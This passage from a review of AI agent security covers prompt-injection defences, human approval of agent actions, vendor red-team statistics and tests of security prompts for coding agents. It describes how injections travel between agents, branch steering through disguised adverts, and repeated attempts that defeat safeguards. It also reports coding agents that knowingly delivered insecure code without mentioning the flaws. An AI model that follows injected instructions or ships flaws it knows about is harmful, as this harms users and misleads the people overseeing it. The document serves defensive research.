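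Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds agent-security tools, warn that researchers have mostly tested such systems against fixed attacks, which also made many filters look strong. This matters less for control-flow integrity, which follows from the design, than for the policies, the tags and the code. In their small test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, the fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, as they acknowledge, because it did worse than the fixed one. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

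### Extensions and alternatives from 2026

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent took job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. An injection in the database ended up in the coordinator's message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request and based its plan on it, so it sent the summary to the right colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

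Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In their tests of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The loss from ordinary CaMeL was smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a program before seeing the data.

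Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to plan for, because the planner has to anticipate every window that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write programs with about 40 branches, compared with about four for an AgentDojo task. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but it was still vulnerable to what they call branch steering. For example, if a program includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click on it. Control-flow integrity does not prevent this, because the click is part of the plan.

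*Kairos* (2026) describes a system that blocks individual harmful effects and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the user's request, without requiring a fixed program. On AgentDyn it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed almost as many tasks as an undefended one (51.7% against 53.3%), but under attack it completed far fewer (37.1% against 55.5%).

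CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs, to avoid wasting work when a policy would refuse a late step. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might analyse an alert for some time before finding that the program has no approval step. CaMeLoT finds the omission at the start and prompts the planner to correct it.

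### Human approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of these designs. Benchmarks let the undefended agent take every action without asking, but agents in real use often have to wait for a person's approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, can read on its own but asks the user to approve other tool calls. A system that tracks where its data came from can skip the approval request when an action complies with policy.

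Kolluri and colleagues counted the human approvals that agents needed on AgentDojo, using the model o3-mini. An agent that asked about every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, counting only the tasks it completed. Tracking the data reduced the average to 32.4. FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also hides untrusted data from the planner and needed 18.8. Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent.

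Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of each action separately, but then has to notice if an attacker has added an eleventh task. The experiment assumed, without testing, that users would stop every malicious action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the company's coding assistant and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Of the commands the classifier allowed, testers refused six, and the other 110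 got past both.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated reviewer the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful on their own projects. Data from ordinary use suggests that they are often not very careful there either. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they may think more about a plan than about a single command, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

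Many approval requests are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear, and a few involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them, and that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

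Asking users fewer and better approval questions might help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may approve repeatedly out of fatigue, not preference, so a tool should be careful about treating repeated approval as standing permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action with review by a model and with rules that users write in advance. In its scripted scenario of 18 actions, the reviewing model referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. The user therefore answers ten questions instead of 18, but still has to get those seven right.

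### Engineering work and evidence from real use

Restrictions also take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls Claude Code's sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. CaMeL needs an exact description of what every tool returns, since the planner writes code to handle the output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job. Narisetty and colleagues note that a company has to rewrite its agent to adopt CaMeL, whereas Progent can run in front of an existing one.

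Mistakes in this work can silently remove the protection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A company might also connect a CaMeL agent to a second agent, as in the job applicant example, and assume the guarantee still applies. An auditor would therefore have to check the installed system's tags, policies and connections as well as the design.

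The results for CaMeL, FIDES and their successors come only from benchmarks. Anthropic has published some data from real use of its automated reviewer, but that reviewer can make mistakes and offers no comparable guarantee. The company used a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

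The difference may have other causes, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have differed in experience or in the riskiness of their work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, and the automated reviewer may have affected which sessions the safety systems flagged. Anthropic did not separate harm caused by prompt injection from harm caused by the agent's own mistakes, so the figures cannot show how many attacks either kind of review stopped.

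## Red-team results for released models and agents

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Some cards report how often the finished model obeyed injected instructions, with and without the protections that surround it in the developer's own products. These results are more relevant to everyday use than academic tests of separate defences, but they go out of date quickly because they may not hold for the next version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The figures for Fable 5.1 alone differ widely depending on the attack.

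### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 covers coding, general tool use, browsing and "computer use", in which the agent looks at a screen and operates it as a person would. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the benchmark in the first two rows of the table below and built Shade, the automated attacker used in the next three rows. Anthropic designed the browser test.

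The last column adds safeguards specific to prompt injection. Probes check each tool result for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, auto mode also adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attacks | Tries per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Coding, tools, computer use | Fixed set | 1 | 0.1% | – |
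| Coding, tools, computer use | Fixed set | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| Coding | Older Shade | 200 | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Newer Shade | 200 | 56.87% of tries, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | Attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of tries, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0 of 110 scenarios |

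The two coding rows use the same model and 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the attack success rate rose about sixfold. Both versions had trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic considers this setup very permissive, because a real attacker would not know the target so well.

The probes lowered the share of successful attempts by about 78% for both versions. For the newer version, however, the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore stop most single attempts but very few attackers who can make 200 attempts.

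Opus 4.8, an earlier model, gave most of the valid responses in the coding tests of Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when one triggers, the earlier model can answer in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. With the newer Shade, it handled about 64%, and every successful attack was on a request it handled. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

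Fable 5.1 is still not immune, since 8 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test were against Fable 5.1 itself. The classifiers also decided which requests it saw, and they may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Which model an attack succeeds against hardly matters to a user, because the fallback is part of the product. A safeguard against misuse seems to have made the coding agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

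In the browser test, the attacks succeeded in none of the 110 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that these attacks could break would be about 2.7%. Anthropic took the attacks from tests of Opus 4.7 and reused them on the newer models, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who studies auto mode and looks for a way around it.

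### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also reports low failure rates. According to an August 2026 update covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model. Indirect attacks, which matter more for agents, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the other two models in the family. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports October scores for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

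OpenAI built GPT-Red partly because its latest models had "saturated" the usual tests, as Wallace and colleagues put it. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish between them. A stronger attacker solves that problem, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so an attacker with different methods might do better than GPT-Red's 0.05%.

In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared what the large developers had published on prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered one setting, connectors (links to outside services), and gave a single score against known attacks. Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark, and Google's documents for Gemini 3 included no injection results.

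The most informative test of Gemini 4 is still the one by Kurakin and colleagues, in which Gemini 4 Argon failed in 34 of 100 scenarios without Google's external defences. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on another version, Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, either Carbon is hard to attack or few people have tried.

### Gray Swan's competitions and benchmark

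Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its large 2025 red-teaming challenge, in which participants tried to make agents break their rules. In one successful attack, a user persuaded a medical AI assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. This was a direct injection, because the attacker was the user. The challenge also covered malicious code, misinformation and attacks through images. An overall success rate would combine these different problems, so it would not measure how likely a hostile web page or email is to take over an agent.

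A later competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, focused on indirect injection and collected attacks on 13 models from nine developers, covering 37 harmful behaviours. The website hid the models' names behind pseudonyms that differed for each participant, which made it harder to choose a target by reputation. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, but Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it, so the conditions were not quite equal.

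Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so Dziemian and colleagues distinguish chats, which include every attempt, from submissions. If someone tries 100 attacks, submits the two that look promising, and the judge accepts one, the success rate is 1% per chat or 50% per submission. Anyone comparing competition results needs to know which rate is reported.

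The competition has since become a regular event, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. Gray Swan built the benchmark in the first two rows of the table from 1,804 attacks from the competition that had worked well across models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped create the benchmark, but Gray Swan ran the tests, so the results are not government evaluations.

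At 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. With Shade as the attacker, though, coding was far weaker than computer use. So these results don't show which setting is safest, even for one model.

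The comparison between companies seems fairly sound. Attacks tend to work best on the models they were written for, so Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions. The Claude models ran without injection probes, while the other companies' public services may have had extra protection. The gap is probably too large for small differences in setup to explain. Still, Anthropic is one of the developers that helped create the benchmark, and it chose to publish these results, which a company whose models did badly would have less reason to do.

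### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, an attacker who makes *n* = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

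Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 100 scenarios all have a 1% success rate per attempt, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. The average rate would also be 1% if one scenario fell to every attempt and the other 99 never fell, but then 100 attempts at each would break only one. In general, the more the success rate varies between scenarios, the more applying the formula to the average rate overstates the success of repeated attempts.

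Published results show this effect. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the published rate for one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September card.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Published rate | Rate if independent |
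|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Fable 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

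The formula's estimate is only slightly too high for ten or fifteen attempts, but far too high for 100 or 200. For Fable 5.1, the small difference could come entirely from rounding the 0.1%. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 86% of the time, a higher rate than 200 real attempts achieved against Opus 4.6. Real attempts do worse because, once the easy scenarios have been broken, most of the remaining attempts go into scenarios where attacks hardly ever succeed.

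The Shade results have the same pattern. In the older coding test, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 with reasoning on and no probes. If those successes had been spread evenly, 200 attempts per scenario should have broken about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke seven.

Learning from replies can instead make attackers succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the contests by Jain and colleagues, no attacker beat Opus 4.6 in the first round, so the formula would have predicted no successes later, but attackers who remembered the replies sometimes beat it in later rounds. Gray Swan's benchmark doesn't measure this effect because its attacks are fixed in advance. Its rates for 10 or 15 attempts reflect only the benefit of trying different attacks.

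A single-attempt attack success rate is not enough to estimate the risk from a persistent attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% might rise only slightly over many tries or reach nearly 100%, depending on how concentrated the successes were and how much the attacker could learn.

### Comparing results over time

Two rates are comparable if the attacks, scenarios and settings are the same, which usually means they come from the same document. On comparable tests, Claude models have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's September system card, it fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Between those two models, the share of attempts that succeeded in the browser test without safeguards also fell, from 6.04%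 to 2.64%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

These comparisons do not form a single trend. Opus 5's rate is 2.0% in one and 4.8% in the other, for the same number of attempts on a benchmark from the same company. The model probably did not get worse, since Gray Swan updates its attacks and the September results include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

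The discrepancy is even larger for Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of Anthropic's June card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70%. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests as a fallback in September, but this can't fully explain the increase, because Opus 4.8's own rate in the June card was only 2.09%. The attacker or the settings must also have changed. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the models to reason before answering.

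The indirect failure rate of OpenAI's models fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. That is an improvement of about a quarter if OpenAI used the same attacks in August and October. If the October attacks were harder, the real improvement was larger, and if they were easier, there may have been none.

The ranking of models can change with the version of the attack tool. In coding tests without probes, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, while the newer version succeeded in 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the three both times, at 0.3% and 19.47%.

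### From test rates to a deployed application

These percentages measure how often attacks succeed in test environments, and TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures are not the probability of a breach in a live product. A deployed application differs from these tests in its safeguards, its tools and the attacks it receives.

Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic tested four models as browser agents, each against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 failed to resist 13.8% of the attacks it encountered, and Opus 4.5 failed to resist 8.0%. Improved safeguards reduced these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, so the weaker Sonnet 4.5 with them did much better than Opus 4.5 without them. Anthropic's earlier safeguards had lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%. A company buying an agent therefore needs to know which safeguards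 it includes and what attacks the supplier tested them against. A company building its own agent on the same model may not get the protections in Anthropic's products.

The risk also depends on the application's tools. Gray Swan's scenarios involve serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making payments, but a company that connects its own payment system or customer database makes possible attacks that no published scenario covers. A low attack success rate on a developer's coding tests is therefore poor evidence about an agent that approves insurance claims.

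Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real conditions, because real attackers do not know the target deployment and risk being detected if they keep trying. This argument is fair for an internal company system but less convincing for a widely sold product, since an attacker could buy an account and practise on it without the intended victim noticing.

Practice matters because attackers can reuse what works. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. The copies are identical and many may reach the same model, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together than independently. Most such emails would probably fail everywhere, while an occasional one would work in a large share of the inboxes. If the success rate averaged 0.1%, an email would hijack one agent per thousand on average, but the damage would come in rare, large events. An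 attacker who tests the emails first can send only the ones that work, and that average would then no longer apply.

The published rates are therefore most useful for comparing models within a single test. To estimate its own risk, a company would have to attack its finished application, including its tools and safeguards, and report how many scenarios had at least one successful attack as well as how many attempts succeeded. Some outside testing is starting to target finished applications. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Reflection and other developers are co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty in which participants attack production agents, the software that customers run around a model.

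## Experiments on security instructions for AI coding assistants

OpenSSF's guide cites no test of its sample security rules, but researchers have since tested similar, shorter rules. Most of their experiments compare the code an agent writes with and without an extra instruction. To identify insecure code, some count scanner findings, which may be false alarms, while others attack the finished program or check whether the agent repeats a known flaw.

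### One paragraph and 400 applications

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports the largest controlled test on complete applications. Andročec wrote specifications for 100 web applications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 each built each application twice, using prompts that were identical except that one ended with a paragraph of mandatory security requirements based on OWASP's Top 10 for web applications.

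The paragraph reads like a condensed version of OpenSSF's sample. Its instructions to the agent are to use parameterised queries, strong password hashing, secure cookies and security headers, check user input, enforce access control so that users can act only on their own data, keep secrets out of the code, and hide internal errors from users.

Andročec ran the same scanners on all 400 applications. Some scanners checked the code and package list, and others sent requests to the running application. Andročec excluded 832 findings that probably came from the test setup, which left 6,721.

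| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All scanner findings | 4,019 | 2,702 | −33% |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 | −48% |
| High-severity advisories about dependencies | 198 | 344 | +74% |
| Declared dependencies per application | 3.1 | 6.4 | +106% |

For Claude Code, a statistical model that adjusts for programming language and complexity gives a rate ratio of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), which means that the paragraph reduced the expected number of findings by 35%. The ratio for Codex was 0.69, and the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance.

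The paragraph seemed to help less with complex applications. The ratios were 0.63 and 0.59 for the two simpler groups of specifications, and 0.70 and 0.74 for the two more complex ones. Andročec's explanation is that most of the reduction came from settings such as headers and cookies, which have to be set correctly only once per application, whatever its size. The evidence for this trend is weak, though, because the intervals overlap.

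The instruction also overlaps with the measurement, because the paragraph requires security headers and the scanners check for them. Adding the headers improves security, but scanners are much less able to tell whether one customer can open another customer's invoice, because that depends on what the application is for. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about access control, although the paragraph requires that too. Andročec did not confirm that any of the findings were exploitable. The build check showed that 386 of the 400 applications ran, but not that they fully met their specifications.

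The test had no placebo, such as an equally long paragraph on another subject, so some of the improvement may come from a longer and more demanding prompt. The security paragraph also increased the median time per application, from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex.

### Why the number of dependency advisories rose

An advisory is a public notice that some version of a package has a known flaw. Scanners look up every package an application declares, and every package those depend on. An application with more packages therefore tends to have more advisories, even if the agent chose each package equally well.

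To adjust for this, Andročec split the number of advisories into two factors:

*advisories per application* = *declared packages* × *advisories per declared package*

The comparison covers only 86 pairs of server-side JavaScript (Node.js) applications, because the scanner for Python packages did not report severity and no scanner checked the PHP packages. Without the security paragraph, applications averaged 4.49 packages, with 0.487 high-severity advisories per package, or about 2.19 advisories per application. With it, they averaged 9.87 packages, with 0.398 advisories per package, or about 3.93 per application. The number of packages rose by a factor of 2.20 and the number of advisories by only 1.79, so the rate per package fell by 18%. Averaging the individual applications' rates instead shows almost no change (0.366 and 0.371).

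The adjustment shows that the added packages were no worse on average than the others. But whoever runs the application still has to deal with about four advisories instead of two. Many concern tools that compile part of a package during installation, so a visitor to the website may be unable to exploit them.

Some of the added packages had no purpose. In 38 of the pairs, the specification described an application without users or accounts, but the agents declared login or session packages in 36 of them when the prompt included the paragraph, compared with 17 when it did not. They apparently treated requirements about passwords and session cookies as features to build. This supports OpenSSF's warning that irrelevant instructions can do harm.

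The choice of package also made a large difference to the number of high-severity advisories. With the paragraph, 79 of the Node.js applications declared a package for password hashing, session storage or database access from one of two lists that Andročec compared. The 67 applications with at least one listed package that needed compiling had an average of 5.1 high-severity advisories. The other 12 used only alternatives that avoided the affected build tools, and had none. The paragraph's wording may have contributed, because it specifies "bcrypt or Argon2" for hashing, and bcrypt is also the name of one of the affected packages. The alternative package bcryptjs provides the same algorithm.

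Andročec suggests naming safe packages in the prompt. This is promising but untested, since Andročec noticed the pattern only after seeing the data and Claude Code wrote 11 of the 12 unaffected applications. Someone would also have to keep updating the list, because a package with no advisories today may have one next month.

### Smaller tasks and more specific hints

Experiments on short programs have had less consistent results. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for five models writing code in Java, C++, C and Python. According to Andročec, the prompts changed which weaknesses appeared but did not significantly reduce their total number.

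*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Python code. Two weaknesses, running system commands that contain untrusted input and turning untrusted data into program objects, made up a large share of the findings regardless of the prompt. Because these are shares of all findings, the total could still have fallen even if the shares stayed stable.

More specific advice seems to work better on short programs. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues, 2026) presents a structured prompt that combines general security rules, safeguards for the programming language, and advice on the weakness the task is likely to produce. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) gives the result as a 94.5% reduction on LLMSecEval, a set of tasks. Each task targets a known weakness, so the right advice is easy to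 choose, but a developer asking for an ordinary feature usually doesn't know what the agent will get wrong.

Even the right hint may achieve little in a large project. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 features that human programmers had written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature from its project, asked an agent to write it again, and ran separate tests for function and security. They then compared three prompts, using Claude 4 Sonnet.

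| Prompt | Solutions that work | Solutions that work and are secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent first lists the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

With the hints, the agent produced fewer working solutions, but a larger share of them were secure. The net gain was only five or six secure features out of 186. When the agent listed the weaknesses itself, it named about seven per task and still often missed the right one.

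SusVibes measured what more specific hints add to a general security reminder, which the first prompt in the table already contained. It therefore did not test whether a general reminder helps, though people often cite it as evidence that security prompts do not work. Andročec, by contrast, compared a full paragraph of requirements with none.

### Asking for production-ready code

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) tested several much shorter additions. They started with 70 vulnerabilities that agents had introduced into real applications. For each one, they restored the project to a state without the vulnerability and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each configuration three times per vulnerability and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

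| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned, of 210 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt says the code must be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions and checks | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
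| Weaker model | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 55 | 26.2% |

The most effective addition did not mention security. The agents may already have been able to write the secure version, and done so more often when the addition suggested that real people would use the code. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. The success of this addition also makes the missing placebo in Andročec's experiment more important, since another demanding instruction might have produced part of the improvement.

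The detailed technical prompt nearly doubled the failure rate. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that the agent had followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. This suggests that developers should not treat a precise specification as a substitute for security requirements. The prompt described how to build the feature, so the result may not apply to a detailed list of security rules.

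No addition worked for every kind of flaw. Asking for production-ready code reduced failures to follow unstated security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. But when the project itself contained an insecure instruction, such as a request to store a secret key in the code with a trivial cipher, the flaw appeared in three of 12 runs, compared with one of 12 at baseline. That is too few runs to show that the phrase made matters worse, but there is no sign that it overrides a bad instruction.

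The experiment's results also varied by chance. In 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and configuration, three identical runs did not all have the same outcome. Experiments that run each task once therefore need many tasks before a small difference is good evidence of a real effect.

### New projects and existing code

Andročec suggests that security instructions help most when an agent builds an application from scratch, because the agent then chooses the defaults. In an existing project, someone has already configured the cookies and headers, and the remaining risk is mostly in the program's logic. This would explain why the paragraph of instructions reduced findings in new applications while the hints in SusVibes had little effect.

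Other results fit this explanation less well. Deng and colleagues also asked agents to change existing projects, and a short phrase more than halved the rate at which flaws returned. Kharma and colleagues tested short, new programs, yet the prompts did not significantly reduce the total number of weaknesses.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it tests in both settings the same general reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The reminder substantially improved new web backends for all three agents tested on them. It also improved results for all five agents that filled in missing parts of real C and C++ projects.

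The reminder came from BaxBench, a test set that Mark Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to Andročec, BaxBench has 392 backend tasks, and the reminder helped reasoning models on them but not other models. The hints in SusVibes were also tested on a 2025 model. Newer models may make better use of a vague request for secure code.

Whether a project is new is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The experiments also differ in their models, the flaws they look for, and whether the comparison prompt already mentions security. A better test would give the same agents the same instruction in new and existing projects and look for the same flaws in both.

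Existing code affects security because agents copy it. In the C and C++ tasks of *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and in 42% when that code was insecure. With the reminder, these rates rose to 100% and 68%. Without any instruction, the five agents wrote secure code 25 to 49 percentage points more often when the surrounding code was secure than when it was insecure.

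Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Including a consistency instruction in a rules file could therefore spread old flaws. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap, but for new backends it also reduced the benefit of having secure code nearby. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general instead of learning to pick out the good examples.

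### Asking the agent to check its work

OpenSSF advises developers to have the assistant review its answer for problems and then fix them. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, adding a request for self-review to the original prompt had almost no effect. A separate question afterwards may work better. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, the researchers asked agents whether vulnerable code they had written contained any bugs. The agents identified the relevant flaw in 69.9% of cases on average.

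The agents rarely mentioned these flaws without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers did not ask the same question of agents that had written secure code, so the experiment did not measure how many false alarms a routine review would produce. Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing it without breaking something else.

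Surikov tested a process in which one model wrote a short Python program, a second reviewed it, and the first then revised its code. Surikov ran this process ten times on 26 tasks with each of four Claude models. The average number of scanner findings fell by 42%. In a second version, the first model also received the results of two scanners before revising, and findings fell by 57%.

The second version gave the model results from the same two scanners that measured the outcome. This partly told the model what would be checked, so the real improvement may be smaller than the measured one. Between 15% and 22% of the revisions introduced at least one new kind of finding, so it makes sense to scan again after every fix. The benefit was smallest for Opus 4.8, which had written the cleanest first drafts. Findings in its programs fell by 9% with the review alone and by 29% with the scanner results.

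Surikov also cites evidence against OpenSSF's advice not to tell the assistant to act as a security expert. Bruni and colleagues tested 20 prompting techniques on three GPT models and found that a security-minded persona reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%. Because 56% is the best case, the result does not contradict the experiments in which personas helped little, but it suggests that OpenSSF's advice should not be a firm rule.

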